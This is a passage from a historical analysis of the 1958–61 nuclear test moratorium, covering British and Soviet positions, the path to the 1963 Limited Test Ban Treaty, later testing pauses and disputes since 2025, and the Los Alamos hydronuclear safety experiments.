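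Moore's fuller account, *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* (2026), covers the end of the pause. In 1961–62 Britain and the United States agreed to resume testing together, with Britain testing underground in Nevada and the United States testing in the atmosphere at the British site on Christmas Island in the Pacific. In the archives, Moore finds great reluctance in London and no strong lobbying for tests from the military or the atomic scientists. Ministers found it convenient to call the tests a technical necessity, but their main reason was political, to support the United States. The scientists at Aldermaston, the British weapons laboratory, were meanwhile working on ways to detect tests and police a ban.

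"Always" goes too far, since the British resisted a stop in 1958 until they could count on American weapon designs. Moore's evidence is much stronger for the years afterwards. The two explanations are compatible, since the American designs help to explain when Britain became willing to stop, and the archives suggest that by 1961 its reluctance to start again was real. Britain is therefore weak evidence that a country can resist the temptation to resume testing, since few people there felt it. But Britain did make it harder for Washington to leave the moratorium. Critics counted this allied pressure as part of the trap, while Macmillan wanted Britain to exert it.

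### What the pause gave the 1963 treaty

The main achievement defenders of the pause can claim is the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three powers signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, credit the moratorium with helping to bring it about. All three are physicists who worked on later test bans, so they have a stake in the idea, but the treaty's basic bargain does date from the pause. On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower, with Macmillan's support, proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometres and leave the rest for later. Khrushchev called the offer "deceptive to the world" and held out for a full ban. Four years later he accepted a similar partial ban, covering the atmosphere, outer space and the seas.

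The Soviet position on inspection also changed during the pause, although Kennedy thought the pause had removed any reason for the Soviets to change it.

| Date | Soviet position on inspections of its territory |
|---|---|
| April–May 1959 | A fixed yearly number of visits, with no vote on each one |
| July 1960 | Three visits a year (the West asked for 20) |
| June 1961 | Still three a year |
| Late 1961, after testing resumed | No visits, only each country's own monitoring |
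| End of 1962 | Two or three a year |

The Americans never accepted three inspections as enough, and in early 1961 the Soviet government went back on other parts of the control system. But the Soviets made their best offer on inspections during the moratorium and withdrew it soon after testing resumed.

Crediting the pause with the treaty itself is harder. Khrushchev kept refusing a limited ban until late spring 1963, and the changes by then were mostly political. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and both worried about new nuclear states, Kennedy especially about China. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington calling for lower tensions and a new effort on the test ban, and Khrushchev praised it as the best by any president since Roosevelt. Kennedy also declared in the speech that the United States would not test in the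 atmosphere as long as other states did not. He had rejected uninspected moratoriums fifteen months earlier, but he could make an exception for the atmosphere because other countries could detect a test there from far away.

The negotiators were then able to finish within weeks because the talks of 1958–1962 had already shown which part of the problem could be solved and which could not, and the pause had kept those talks going through two administrations. That seems a fair measure of the pause's contribution, which did not include the will to sign.

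The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and 108 countries eventually joined. Burr and Montford call it a significant success for public health, because the superpowers stopped putting fallout into the air. They also point out that it made underground testing routine, which helped the superpowers keep improving their weapons. France and China refused to sign. France carried out 50 more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and followed it with 22 more atmospheric tests.

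### Three conditions for cooperation

If the pause was useful, it is worth knowing what held it up. McDonnell compares it with two other attempts at nuclear cooperation between the superpowers. One was Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955, under which each side would have let the other photograph its territory from the air. The other was an understanding of 1964–66 about American nuclear weapons based with NATO allies, which cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate, and to keep cooperating, when

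- their officials do not think the arrangement will leave one side better off relative to the other;
- they are looking years or decades ahead, and will give up easy short-term benefits;
- cheating is hard to hide, so that the risk of exposure outweighs the gain.

| | Open Skies, 1955 | Test pause, 1958 | Test pause, 1961 | NATO nuclear sharing, 1964–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | Large, for the United States | Experts disagreed | Growing fear of Soviet gains | None that mattered |
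| Time horizon | Short | Long | Short | Long |
| Hiding a breach | Hard | Apparently hard | Apparently easy | Hard |
| Outcome | Soviet refusal | Pause began | Pause collapsed | Agreement |

By McDonnell's account, all three conditions worsened during the pause. Hardtack II, the American test series of autumn 1958, suggested that seismographs would miss much larger underground explosions than the Geneva experts had believed. American officials decided they needed more inspections than the Soviet Union would allow. As they became less sure of catching a cheat, they worried more about what a cheat might gain. Finally, after Khrushchev took a hard line on Berlin and inspections at the Vienna summit in June 1961, Kennedy gave up on a lasting ban. He told congressional leaders that the main question was how to get out of the negotiations "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible".

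This is convincing as a description, but as a forecast it would have put the end of the pause much too early. The Hardtack II results were in by January 1959. In February Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, told a White House meeting that the Americans no longer expected an acceptable treaty and that propaganda had "moved into the ascendency". Two of the three conditions had therefore turned against cooperation within about three months of the start, but the pause lasted another thirty months.

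The condition about relative gains is awkward too. McDonnell says that American experts had reached no consensus in 1958 on who would benefit, but he later answers "Yes" to whether cooperation seemed likely to favour one side, because the United States was ahead, and finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed a pause at all. If the later answer is right, one condition was missing from the start. His questions are also mainly about what American officials believed, although the Soviet government ended the pause. And with three conditions and three cases, which were chosen partly because their outcomes differed, some pattern was likely to fit.

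McDonnell's evidence suggests that fear of blame also kept the pause going. The pursuit of propaganda advantage, which he treats as short-term thinking that wears cooperation down, seems to have helped in this case. Neither government wanted to test first, so each waited for the other. In June 1961 Dean Rusk suggested offering a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests, so that the Soviet Union would take the blame if it refused and then tested. He also proposed that if the Americans tested first, they should neither admit nor deny it. In April 1961 American intelligence analysts judged that fear of the political damage from exposure had probably kept the Soviet Union from testing in secret, even though they might well have missed a small test.

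A pause that holds because each side fears being blamed for ending it can survive the collapse of trust, as this one did, but it is only as strong as the leaders' concern for their reputations. An observer in 1959 who understood this would have known to watch that concern, but could hardly have predicted when the pause would end.

### Pauses after 1963

Like Khrushchev, Mikhail Gorbachev began with a unilateral halt, stopping Soviet underground tests on 6 August 1985, forty years after the bombing of Hiroshima. He first planned to pause until the end of the year, then extended the pause through 1986, but President Ronald Reagan did not want to join.

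Von Hippel and colleagues, who took part, describe an unexpected result that began in May 1986, when the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to run earthquake-monitoring stations together around both countries' test sites. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the main Soviet site. In August the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate backed a halt six years later, and in October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American tests and required talks on a full ban.

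An uninspected pause that the other side had refused to join led, within a year, to American instruments on Soviet soil, which the critics of 1961 would have thought very unlikely. But Gorbachev was already committed to openness and wanted to draw the Americans in, and no Soviet leader in 1960 had let private groups do this. The pause gave him a reason to offer monitoring because he chose to treat it as one.

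The United States carried out its last test in September 1992, so its present pause has lasted 34 years, compared with 34 months for the first. In 1996 negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then only North Korea has. According to *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time"), a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 179 countries had ratified the treaty by September 2026. It is still not in force because it lacks the required ratifications of nine countries, including the United States. The big powers' moratoriums are therefore legally voluntary, as they were in 1960.

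McDonnell's condition about cheating fits this longer pause well. A worldwide monitoring network now makes all but very small explosions hard to hide, even though the treaty is not in force. His condition about relative gains fits less well. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests, more than half of the world's total, and specialists quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) said that new testing would let other countries catch up on nuclear knowledge. Eisenhower's science advisers made the same case for stopping in 1958. Russia and China have gone along with the pause despite the American advantage, which suggests that unequal gains need not break a pause if the side that is behind has other reasons to keep it.

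### The strain since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Few people knew what he meant; some expected explosions and others missile flights. Lewis and Stein (2025), two arms control specialists, pointed out in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called resuming tests "very responsible". Two days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests in preparation were "not nuclear explosions".

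The order is based on a US allegation that Russia and China have secretly carried out very small nuclear tests, which both deny. Early in 2026 the United States made the charge against China specific, naming an event at the Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, who directs a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty, reviewed the evidence in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) and found the data from the international network and civilian stations inconclusive. Von Hippel and colleagues add that the United States has offered no evidence for Russian tests. If the treaty were in force, foreign inspectors could visit a suspicious site at short notice. Because it is not, the accusation remains unresolved, much as American suspicions did in 1961.

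Officials have treated even talk of testing as a danger. On 31 August 2026 the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption could bring "reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press). The same day Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the monitoring network, published an appeal in Russia for governments to ratify the treaty. He replied directly to the objection about restraint in the appeal's title, *Ограничение испытаний было сознательным выбором* ("Limiting tests was a conscious choice"; Floyd, 2026). On 24 September the Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *Захарова* (2026) that the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, had called Trump's order in effect a direct threat to the moratorium. She added that Russia was still keeping its own voluntary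 pause.

No country had responded with an open test by mid-November. In *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”* (2026), a 17 November report by Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, Floyd still described a resumption of testing as a possibility that could set off a "domino effect".

Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes a US experiment with ordinary explosives that should help American monitors recognise a muffled nuclear test of the kind the United States accuses China of conducting. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to go further and agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites to show that they are doing nothing forbidden there. Talks on something similar may have begun. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported on 6 October that the Trump administration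 was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

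## The Soviet case that the pause favoured the West

Eisenhower's science advisers had wanted to stop testing partly because a halt would preserve an American lead. The Soviet government agreed that it would, and by 1961 was citing this as an objection to the pause. It made its case in a note to Washington on 5 July, in a 31 August statement announcing that it would resume testing, and in Khrushchev's 9 September reply to Kennedy and Macmillan. The Soviet mission in New York circulated the note in the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 5 Jul 1961 from the Permanent Mission* (1961) and the other two in the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 Sep 1961 from the Permanent Representative of the USSR* (1961).

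Soviet officials wrote these texts for a world audience, and Khrushchev gave partly different reasons in private. But a government looking for an excuse may well pick a true grievance, so each complaint needs checking.

### More tests, and a lead to protect

In its August statement, the Soviet government recalled that it had stopped testing alone in March 1958, although this carried "a certain risk" because the United States and Britain had carried out more explosions. In September Khrushchev went further, claiming a right on moral and security grounds to as many tests as the Western powers had held. He noted that Western leaders themselves said security depended on a balance of forces.

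He was right about the numbers. By later counts the United States had carried out about 195 tests when the pause began, Britain 21 and the Soviet Union just over 80, or roughly five Western tests for every two Soviet ones. More tests do not prove a better arsenal, but American experts also believed that the United States was ahead and that a pause kept it there, as the Panofsky panel said in July 1961.

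Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, came close to telling Khrushchev the same thing when they met on 26 July. According to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he said that the balance would hold if neither country tested. If both did, the outcome was unclear, and Washington was asking whether the Soviet Union would catch up or pull ahead. McCloy was trying to persuade Khrushchev to stay in the pause, but his argument could also have supported a Soviet case for leaving it. A State Department paper of 1961 likewise presumed that renewed testing would favour the Soviet Union.

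Any state that was behind in testing would have found the pause uncomfortable. But the Soviet Union had also been behind in 1958, when it proposed the pause, and apart from four French explosions the number of tests had not changed since. The complaint explains why the pause was worth less to the Soviet Union than to the United States, but not why the Soviet Union left in 1961 rather than a year earlier. Khrushchev's claim to an equal number of tests could lead to a new pause only if the Americans agreed to wait while he caught up.

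Khrushchev applied the same reasoning to the proposal by Kennedy and Macmillan (1961), in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*, that the three governments stop atmospheric tests at once, with no new inspection. They made the offer on 3 September, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. Khrushchev replied that the American programme now depended on underground tests, for which shafts and "gigantic" tunnels stood ready in Nevada, so the West would go on improving its weapons while the Soviet Union held itself back. He also complained that Kennedy had ordered underground tests on 5 September without waiting for an answer. The offer had never covered underground tests, and Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, kept it open until 9 September. Still, the imbalance was real, because the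 terms would have stopped the series the Soviet Union had just begun and allowed the American underground tests to continue. In 1963, after completing that series and another, Khrushchev accepted much the same terms.

### Four explosions in the Sahara

France belonged to NATO but had promised nothing about testing. It exploded its first four nuclear devices in the atmosphere near Reggane, in the Algerian desert, on 13 February, 1 April and 27 December 1960 and 25 April 1961. The largest yielded about 65 kilotons and the four together about 78, according to *France's Nuclear Tests*, a table on the Atomic Archive website. *Time* called the tests "scrawny" and described two as near-failures.

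The Soviet government asked Western readers whether the United States and Britain would put up with Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, testing while everybody else held back. By September Khrushchev was alleging a "division of roles" in which the Americans and British dragged out the Geneva talks to hold up Soviet weapons while France set off one device after another. A Czechoslovak statement to the United Nations repeated the charge that the United States and Britain had in effect supported France.

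The comparison with Czechoslovakia is fair, and Washington probably would not have stayed calm. But Soviet conduct at the time makes the complaint less convincing. Five weeks after the first French test, the Soviet Union accepted the American seismic threshold on conditions unrelated to France. According to Menzies's chronology, the Soviet delegation at Geneva first raised French testing on 21 March 1961, thirteen months after it began and after three explosions.

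On 15 May 1961 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, formally warned that further tests by France or any other NATO power might oblige the Soviet Union to resume its own, as The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961) reported. France then held no test before the Soviet Union resumed testing, as the acting American delegate, Charles Stelle, pointed out at Geneva on 9 September. The August statement nevertheless accused France of continuing to test despite Soviet warnings.

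Tsarapkin's warning was one of several. In July 1960 he had said that American nuclear explosions for research on underground detection would free the Soviet Union to test, according to a news agency report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. In Vienna, Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would start testing when the Americans did, according to the State Department's record of Kennedy's briefing to congressional leaders.

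| Date | What would free the Soviet Union to test | Had it happened by 31 August 1961? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 1959 | The Western powers resume testing | Not the United States or Britain; France had never stopped |
| 21 July 1960 | The United States sets off nuclear explosions for detection research | No |
| 15 May 1961 | France or another NATO power tests again | No |
| June 1961 | The United States starts to test | No |

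Nothing on this list released the Soviet Union from its promise unless France counted among the "Western powers" of 1959. The Soviet government did not count France that way when France first tested. In its July note, it cited its continued restraint despite the French explosions as proof that it kept its word.

But it was right to expect more French tests. On 6 July 1961, Couve de Murville told the French ambassador in Washington that France could not consider a test ban without decisive steps to convert existing stocks to peaceful use (*Telegram from Maurice Couve de Murville to Hervé Alphand*, 1961). France dissociated itself from the Kennedy–Macmillan offer two days after it appeared, according to a telegram listed in the State Department's *September 1961* records. That November, France began a series of 13 underground tests in Algeria.

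### A capable state outside the pause

The French tests were an instance of a problem that can arise in any pause that leaves out a state able to do the forbidden work. If two rivals stop testing while an ally of one of them continues, the ally may share its data with its partner. Even if it does not, its stronger arsenal would count on its partner's side in a war. The other rival cannot see whether data is shared, and no promise forbids sharing it, so it has to judge how close the two allied governments are to tell whether its opponent is really holding back.

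How much this matters depends partly on how far behind the outsider is. When France exploded its first fission devices, the United States had already tested fusion weapons of up to fifteen megatons, so American designers had little to learn from the French tests. The Soviet government conceded that the French blasts were "comparatively small" but said their political effect was many times more dangerous.

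The Soviet case also depended on how freely the allies shared weapons information. Tsarapkin said that the United States and Britain benefited from French results, and both denied it. McCloy told Khrushchev that Washington had refused de Gaulle's requests for weapons information, which had soured relations, and that de Gaulle told the Americans nothing. Khrushchev said he had heard similar reports but did not know how reliable they were. When McCloy repeated that the two countries exchanged no weapons information, Khrushchev said that he had no right to express disbelief, "but I can doubt". In September he cited a new American–French agreement on military uses of atomic energy as proof that NATO members pooled the results of all their tests. The agreement was meant to prepare French forces to use American weapons under NATO, and he offered no evidence that French test data had reached Washington.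 His suspicion was still reasonable, because the United States had been sharing weapons information with Britain since 1958.

It was also unclear whether anyone could make France stop testing. Khrushchev doubted the value of a treaty that France had not joined. He told McCloy that other countries might follow de Gaulle, and asked what sense an agreement would then have. A little later McCloy said that a test ban was possibly the best way to stop de Gaulle, because it would put him under great pressure. Both positions were reasonable, but together they offered no way forward. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* noted that an American return to testing would have deflected criticism from France's own programme, so France had little reason to help.

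The Soviet Union also had an ally outside the moratorium, China. McCloy told Khrushchev he had heard that China might explode a bomb in a year or two, and asked whether Chinese pressure explained the harder Soviet line at Geneva. Khrushchev said there was no pressure. In the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a joint estimate dated 7 September, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet leaders had used the moratorium as one of their arguments for not helping the Chinese. If so, the pause had helped them resist a demanding ally, and they gave up that advantage by testing.

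The powers never solved the problem of French testing. In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy asked de Gaulle in 1963 to keep the French position open while the two governments explored a ban. On 22 July 1963 the under secretary of state, George Ball, sent Kennedy a proposal to offer de Gaulle nuclear assistance, according to a State Department list of documents. The Americans were considering the kind of sharing that Khrushchev had accused them of two years earlier, in order to bring France in. De Gaulle stayed out, and his government later defended its tests with an argument close to Khrushchev's, that partial measures such as the 1963 treaty had only preserved the lead of the best-armed countries. The Soviet Union signed the treaty without France, which suggests that it could have tolerated the French tests in 1961, although by 1963 it had also caught up on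 tests of its own.

### Inspectors and spies

In the August statement the Soviet government accused the West of wanting to cover its territory with "a whole network of spy centres" disguised as control posts. Khrushchev told McCloy that inspection teams travelling around the country would give the American general staff what it had long wanted, and more than U-2 flights had given it. The memorandum he handed Kennedy in Vienna argued more generally that as long as states kept armed forces, "no control can be free from intelligence", so inspection would have to wait until all states had disarmed.

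The Soviet fear of foreign inspectors was reasonable. American spy planes flew over Soviet territory until May 1960, and inspectors travelling to the site of a tremor would have seen a good deal on the way. Secrecy also mattered more to the Soviet Union than to the United States, because it hid how few long-range missiles the Soviets had.

The Soviet government also objected that the Western draft treaty was unfair, because it would have put Soviet territory under permanent inspection while the accompanying moratorium on small underground tests would have lasted only three years. It argued in July that once the moratorium ended, the Americans could find a pretext to resume testing, and the inspectors would then only be collecting intelligence. This is a good point, and on 28 August the Western negotiators tried to address it by proposing consultations before the moratorium expired and a panel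 of experts to review the detection system.

The Soviet case looks weaker on who should run the system, where Moscow changed its position. In January 1960 Tsarapkin had said that among the three thousand million people on earth "we shall always be able to find someone" whom both sides could trust. By July 1961 his government held that no person could be neutral, even though some countries were. It cited the civil war in the Congo, where it accused the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, of serving the colonial powers. That crisis began in the summer of 1960, after Tsarapkin's remark, so the Soviet explanation at least fits the dates.

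Western governments said that the three-member council the Soviet Union now wanted would let Moscow block any inspection. The Soviet government denied this in July. It said the other side could demand an inspection wherever instruments had recorded a suspicious event, up to the agreed yearly number, and neither the council nor any other body could prevent it. If Soviet negotiators meant what they wrote, the remaining dispute over inspections was mostly about whether there would be three a year or at least twelve.

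But the Soviet government undercut its own case in the same documents. It refused to disarm without controls because "bitter experience" had taught it not to rely on its partners' word of honour, yet a test ban without adequate inspection would have required the West to rely on the Soviet Union's word. In August it added that states with nuclear weapons would inevitably be tempted to get round a test ban, which was the West's argument for inspectors. On 30 August the Western delegates offered to draw half of each inspection team from uncommitted countries, and the Soviet Union announced the same day that it would resume testing. The Soviet worry about espionage was real, but by then no concession on inspectors would have kept the Soviet Union in the pause.

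### Talk of resuming, and Berlin

The Soviet government wrote in a July note that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were only waiting for the signal to test, and that the American press did not hide it. The claim was accurate. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, whether to resume testing dominated arms control discussions at the start of Kennedy's presidency. Two days after the note, The Spectator's *Test Case* (1961) described a series of "obviously inspired" leaks to American newspapers that Kennedy was about to affirm his freedom to test.

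By 31 August Moscow had gone further, claiming that the United States was on the threshold of underground tests and was only looking for a pretext. That was an exaggeration, since Kennedy's own panel had just told him that no test was urgent and he had ordered none. The September intelligence estimate suggests that the Soviet leaders knew this. Its drafters thought that Moscow had probably expected an early American resumption at the beginning of 1961, which would have let the Soviet Union follow without blame. They thought it had probably realized by July or August that the United States would not resume soon.

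The public debate over testing in America put the United States at a disadvantage. Soviet readers of the American press could follow the generals and senators who wanted to test, but Americans could not read what Soviet generals were telling Khrushchev. The United States therefore looked closer to resuming tests than it was, and the Soviet Union looked further from resuming them than it was.

The Soviet statements devoted more space to Berlin than to testing. Khrushchev listed an American military budget of more than $50 billion, the call-up of 250,000 reservists, faster production of submarines and missiles, and reinforcements for the garrison in West Berlin. The August statement had compared the danger to 1941, when Hitler attacked the Soviet Union with superior weapons. The American measures were real, and they gave the Soviet Union a reason to want to look strong.

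The White House answered about two hours after the Soviet broadcast. Its statement, held by the American Presidency Project, called the Berlin crisis a "pretext" that the Soviet Union had created by threatening the peace there. The order of events mostly supports this. Khrushchev had announced that he would sign a treaty with East Germany ending Western rights of access to the city, and he told McCloy he would do so even if the Americans declared war. The reinforcements reached West Berlin a week after East Germany began to wall it off, which the August statement did not mention.

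Tests could not have done much for Soviet defences in the Berlin crisis. The intelligence agencies thought it very unlikely that new designs could become usable weapons within months, though proof tests of weapons already in stock might have had some value. They believed that Western firmness over Berlin had almost certainly influenced the timing of the tests. But they also estimated that Soviet crews had been preparing the test sites for many months before Kennedy asked for the power to call up reservists on 25 July.

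## How each government judged whether the others were complying

During the moratorium, no government had to convince anyone else that it was complying or that a rival was. The United States and the Soviet Union both had to make these judgments for themselves within a week of the start.

### Two explosions after the talks opened

The United States and the Soviet Union already watched each other's tests closely. In autumn 1958 the Soviet Union reported 32 American shots in the Pacific, some of them small. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most observers thought Soviet submarines near the test area had detected them. The federation wondered whether Moscow wanted to force the Americans to admit that they had concealed some of the shots.

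When the Geneva talks opened on 31 October, Valerian Zorin was telling the United Nations that the Soviet Union intended to keep testing, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*. On 1 November, the General Assembly passed a Western-backed resolution asking the three powers not to test while they negotiated. The Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1958) reported that the Soviet Union exploded a device hours later, and another on 3 November. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1958) for 3 November carried a late item on nuclear explosions at Kapustin Yar, a missile range in southern Russia. American intelligence therefore noticed the first explosion within two days.

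The Soviet government said openly that, without a permanent ban, it would go on testing until it had matched the number of American and British tests since 31 March. It stopped far short of that number. The Americans had set off more than thirty devices in the Pacific and, by the newsletter's count, another 19 in Nevada, while the Soviet Union had carried out 19 tests since September. Moscow announced no halt, so the other governments could learn that testing had stopped only by waiting.

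The Soviet Union had not agreed to a moratorium, although McDonnell calls the two explosions technical breaches of the moratorium agreement. In August it had declared its March promise void, and the General Assembly could only make recommendations. The explosions did, however, allow the United States to withdraw Eisenhower's offer, which had depended on the Soviet Union not testing.

Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said on 7 November that continued Soviet testing relieved the United States "from any obligation" under its offer to suspend tests. The United States would still continue its suspension "for the time being", and he understood that Britain would too. If the Soviet Union did not also renounce testing "shortly", he would have to reconsider.

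By waiting, Eisenhower left the Nevada test series unfinished. But he told Dulles on 3 November that there had been more testing than thinking, and McDonnell adds that he hoped the Soviet Union would stop. Waiting probably suited him politically as well. Delegates at the United Nations were condemning the Soviet Union for testing during the talks in defiance of a resolution, and an American test would have defied it too.

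Eisenhower's decision to hold off on testing turned out well, but it cannot explain why the Soviet Union stopped, because the last Soviet explosion came four days before his statement. At most, his patience avoided giving Soviet leaders a reason to start again. He never acted on his threat to reconsider, and neither superpower tested between his statement and August 1959, although neither considered itself bound.

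### The promises of 1959

Eisenhower's conditions for a longer suspension were a working inspection system and progress on arms control, and by the next summer he had neither. On 26 August 1959 he still extended the suspension from the end of October to the end of December, over the objections of the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. Time explained that the Geneva talks had just recessed until 12 October to await his meetings with Khrushchev, so without an extension the negotiators would have had less than three weeks before the American pledge ran out. His published conditions were therefore a poor guide for other governments to what he would do.

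The Soviet pledge, made two days later, had no end date and would lapse only if the Western powers resumed testing. The next four months were the only part of the pause when the United States and the Soviet Union were both under a promise not to test.

American officials spent those months arguing over what to say on 31 December. In October Douglas Dillon warned that letting the talks run past that date without decisive action might allow the Soviet Union "a de facto uncontrolled cessation of nuclear tests". McCone told a television audience on 22 November that he would accept an extension only "week-to-week". The Press' *U.S. A-Test Ban* (1959) reported that he said no when asked whether he would go month to month.

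Secretary of State Christian Herter liked extending the moratorium week by week but wanted to keep this private. According to the State Department's record of the December meeting on the moratorium, he proposed saying publicly that the United States had "no present intention" of testing but reserved the right to do so. Nixon objected that negotiations and other events could turn a weekly extension into an indefinite one. Herter also said that the British wanted another moratorium and would probably declare one themselves, and that the Americans could not stop them.

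Eisenhower used harsher language than Herter had suggested. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts for the lack of progress and declared the United States "free to resume" testing. He promised only to announce any resumption in advance and did not say how much notice he would give.

| Period | American promise | Soviet promise |
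|---|---|---|
| 31 October–7 November 1958 | No tests for a year, unless the Soviet Union tested | None |
| 7 November 1958–late August 1959 | None; suspension "for the time being" | None |
| Late August–31 December 1959 | No tests before the end of the year | No tests unless the Western powers resumed |
| 1 January 1960–30 August 1961 | Notice before any test | Unchanged |

McDonnell says that the American position of December 1959 mirrored the Soviet one of August. The two countries behaved alike, but their commitments differed. The Soviet Union had promised not to test on a condition that the United States could break at any time. The United States had promised only to give notice before testing, so a Soviet test would have released it only from that promise. The Soviet government was therefore more tightly bound for the last twenty months of the pause, at least on paper.

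Most American officials thought a Soviet promise was worth little without inspection, so they believed the United States was showing restraint and did not know whether the Soviet Union was. Soviet officials could reply that they had made a promise and the Americans had withdrawn theirs. Each side could sincerely believe it was doing more than the other, and without a joint text nobody could show that either was wrong.

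Soviet negotiators later added new conditions on their own authority, but the Americans had already rewritten their terms twice in 1959 without asking anyone.

### Experiments of less than a pound

Eisenhower's December 1959 statement also said that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experimentation". Few readers could have guessed that this included a programme of small explosions with uranium and plutonium, some of which released nuclear energy. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt 1987), a Los Alamos report, describes how the programme came about.

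A fission weapon contains uranium or plutonium and ordinary high explosive. In the designs of the late 1950s, the explosive compressed the metal until a runaway chain reaction began. A plane crash might also detonate the explosive, but from a single point. Designers wanted to be sure that such an accident would produce no appreciable nuclear yield, a property called one-point safety. In most early weapons they had kept some or all of the nuclear material apart from the explosive. The boosted designs of 1955–56 made that difficult and sometimes impossible.

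Computers of the time could not reliably predict whether a design was safe, so the laboratories tested. More than a third of the 29 tests of boosted designs that Los Alamos ran in its 1955–57 series were safety tests. In June 1959, after reviewing the results, Los Alamos designers Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer reported that safety seemed to depend on exactly where the detonation began, so some weapons that had passed their tests might be unsafe. The finding cast doubt on four types already in service. The military stopped production of some weapons and tightened the rules for handling them.

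On 26 August 1959, the day the United States extended its suspension, Los Alamos proposed investigating weapon safety through hydronuclear experiments instead of normal tests. In these experiments, the crew fires a weapon's explosive around far too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion. The first shot contains so little that no reaction can occur, and each later shot contains slightly more until instruments detect the beginnings of a chain reaction. Designers use the results to work out how the complete weapon would behave in an accident.

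Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, wrote that his staff had to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the president understood its full implications. Eisenhower agreed to the experiments that autumn, but officials still disagreed about what to call them. At the December meeting, the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, spoke of "a problem of definition within a definition" and asked whether any release of nuclear energy amounted to a weapons test.

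Whether the experiments counted as tests mattered to people who wanted to end the pause, because if they did, the need to make weapons safe became a reason to resume testing. Herter suspected the Pentagon of resisting the milder label for that reason, but Gates denied it. McCone said the objection came from his own commission, which feared the publicity and did not want to proceed under the current moratorium.

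The difficulty disappeared within two weeks. On 18 December McCone wrote to Eisenhower recommending approval and promising that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. On 29 December Eisenhower let the pledge lapse and publicly mentioned laboratory experiments. A message to Bradbury dated 31 December reported the president's approval and said this type of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". The timing suggests officials wanted the old pledge to lapse before the experiments were approved.

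Los Alamos fired the first shot on 12 January 1960 and eight more by 11 February, all at depths of 50 to 100 feet. By April it had answered the most urgent safety questions, and no shot had released nuclear energy equivalent to more than about a thousandth of a pound of explosive. The largest release, in June 1961, was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments in all, and Livermore carried out a smaller number in Nevada. The five-kiloton explosions that the Geneva network was meant to identify were roughly ten million times as large as the one-pound limit.

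The programme improved safety by leading Los Alamos to modify a weapon already in service. In 1966 an American bomber carrying weapons of that type crashed near Palomares in Spain. The explosive in one of them detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the change a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely. They had reason to stress this benefit, because they were arguing that a test ban can leave a nuclear power with dangerous weapons.

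### Whether the experiments were breaches

The argument for the experiments is that they released little energy and could teach a weapon designer little. Boosting begins only after a weapon has produced considerable fission yield, and Thorn and Westervelt say that hydronuclear experiments can contribute essentially nothing to new boosted designs. No government had promised to stop laboratory work, and Eisenhower had said publicly that it would continue.

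However, Los Alamos had answered the same safety questions before the pause with shots that it counted as nuclear tests. Between the safety series, the laboratory also used the method to measure how uranium and plutonium behave under pressure. It had lost much of its testing expertise to other work in less than a year, and assembling a new team restored some of the ability it needed to resume underground tests.

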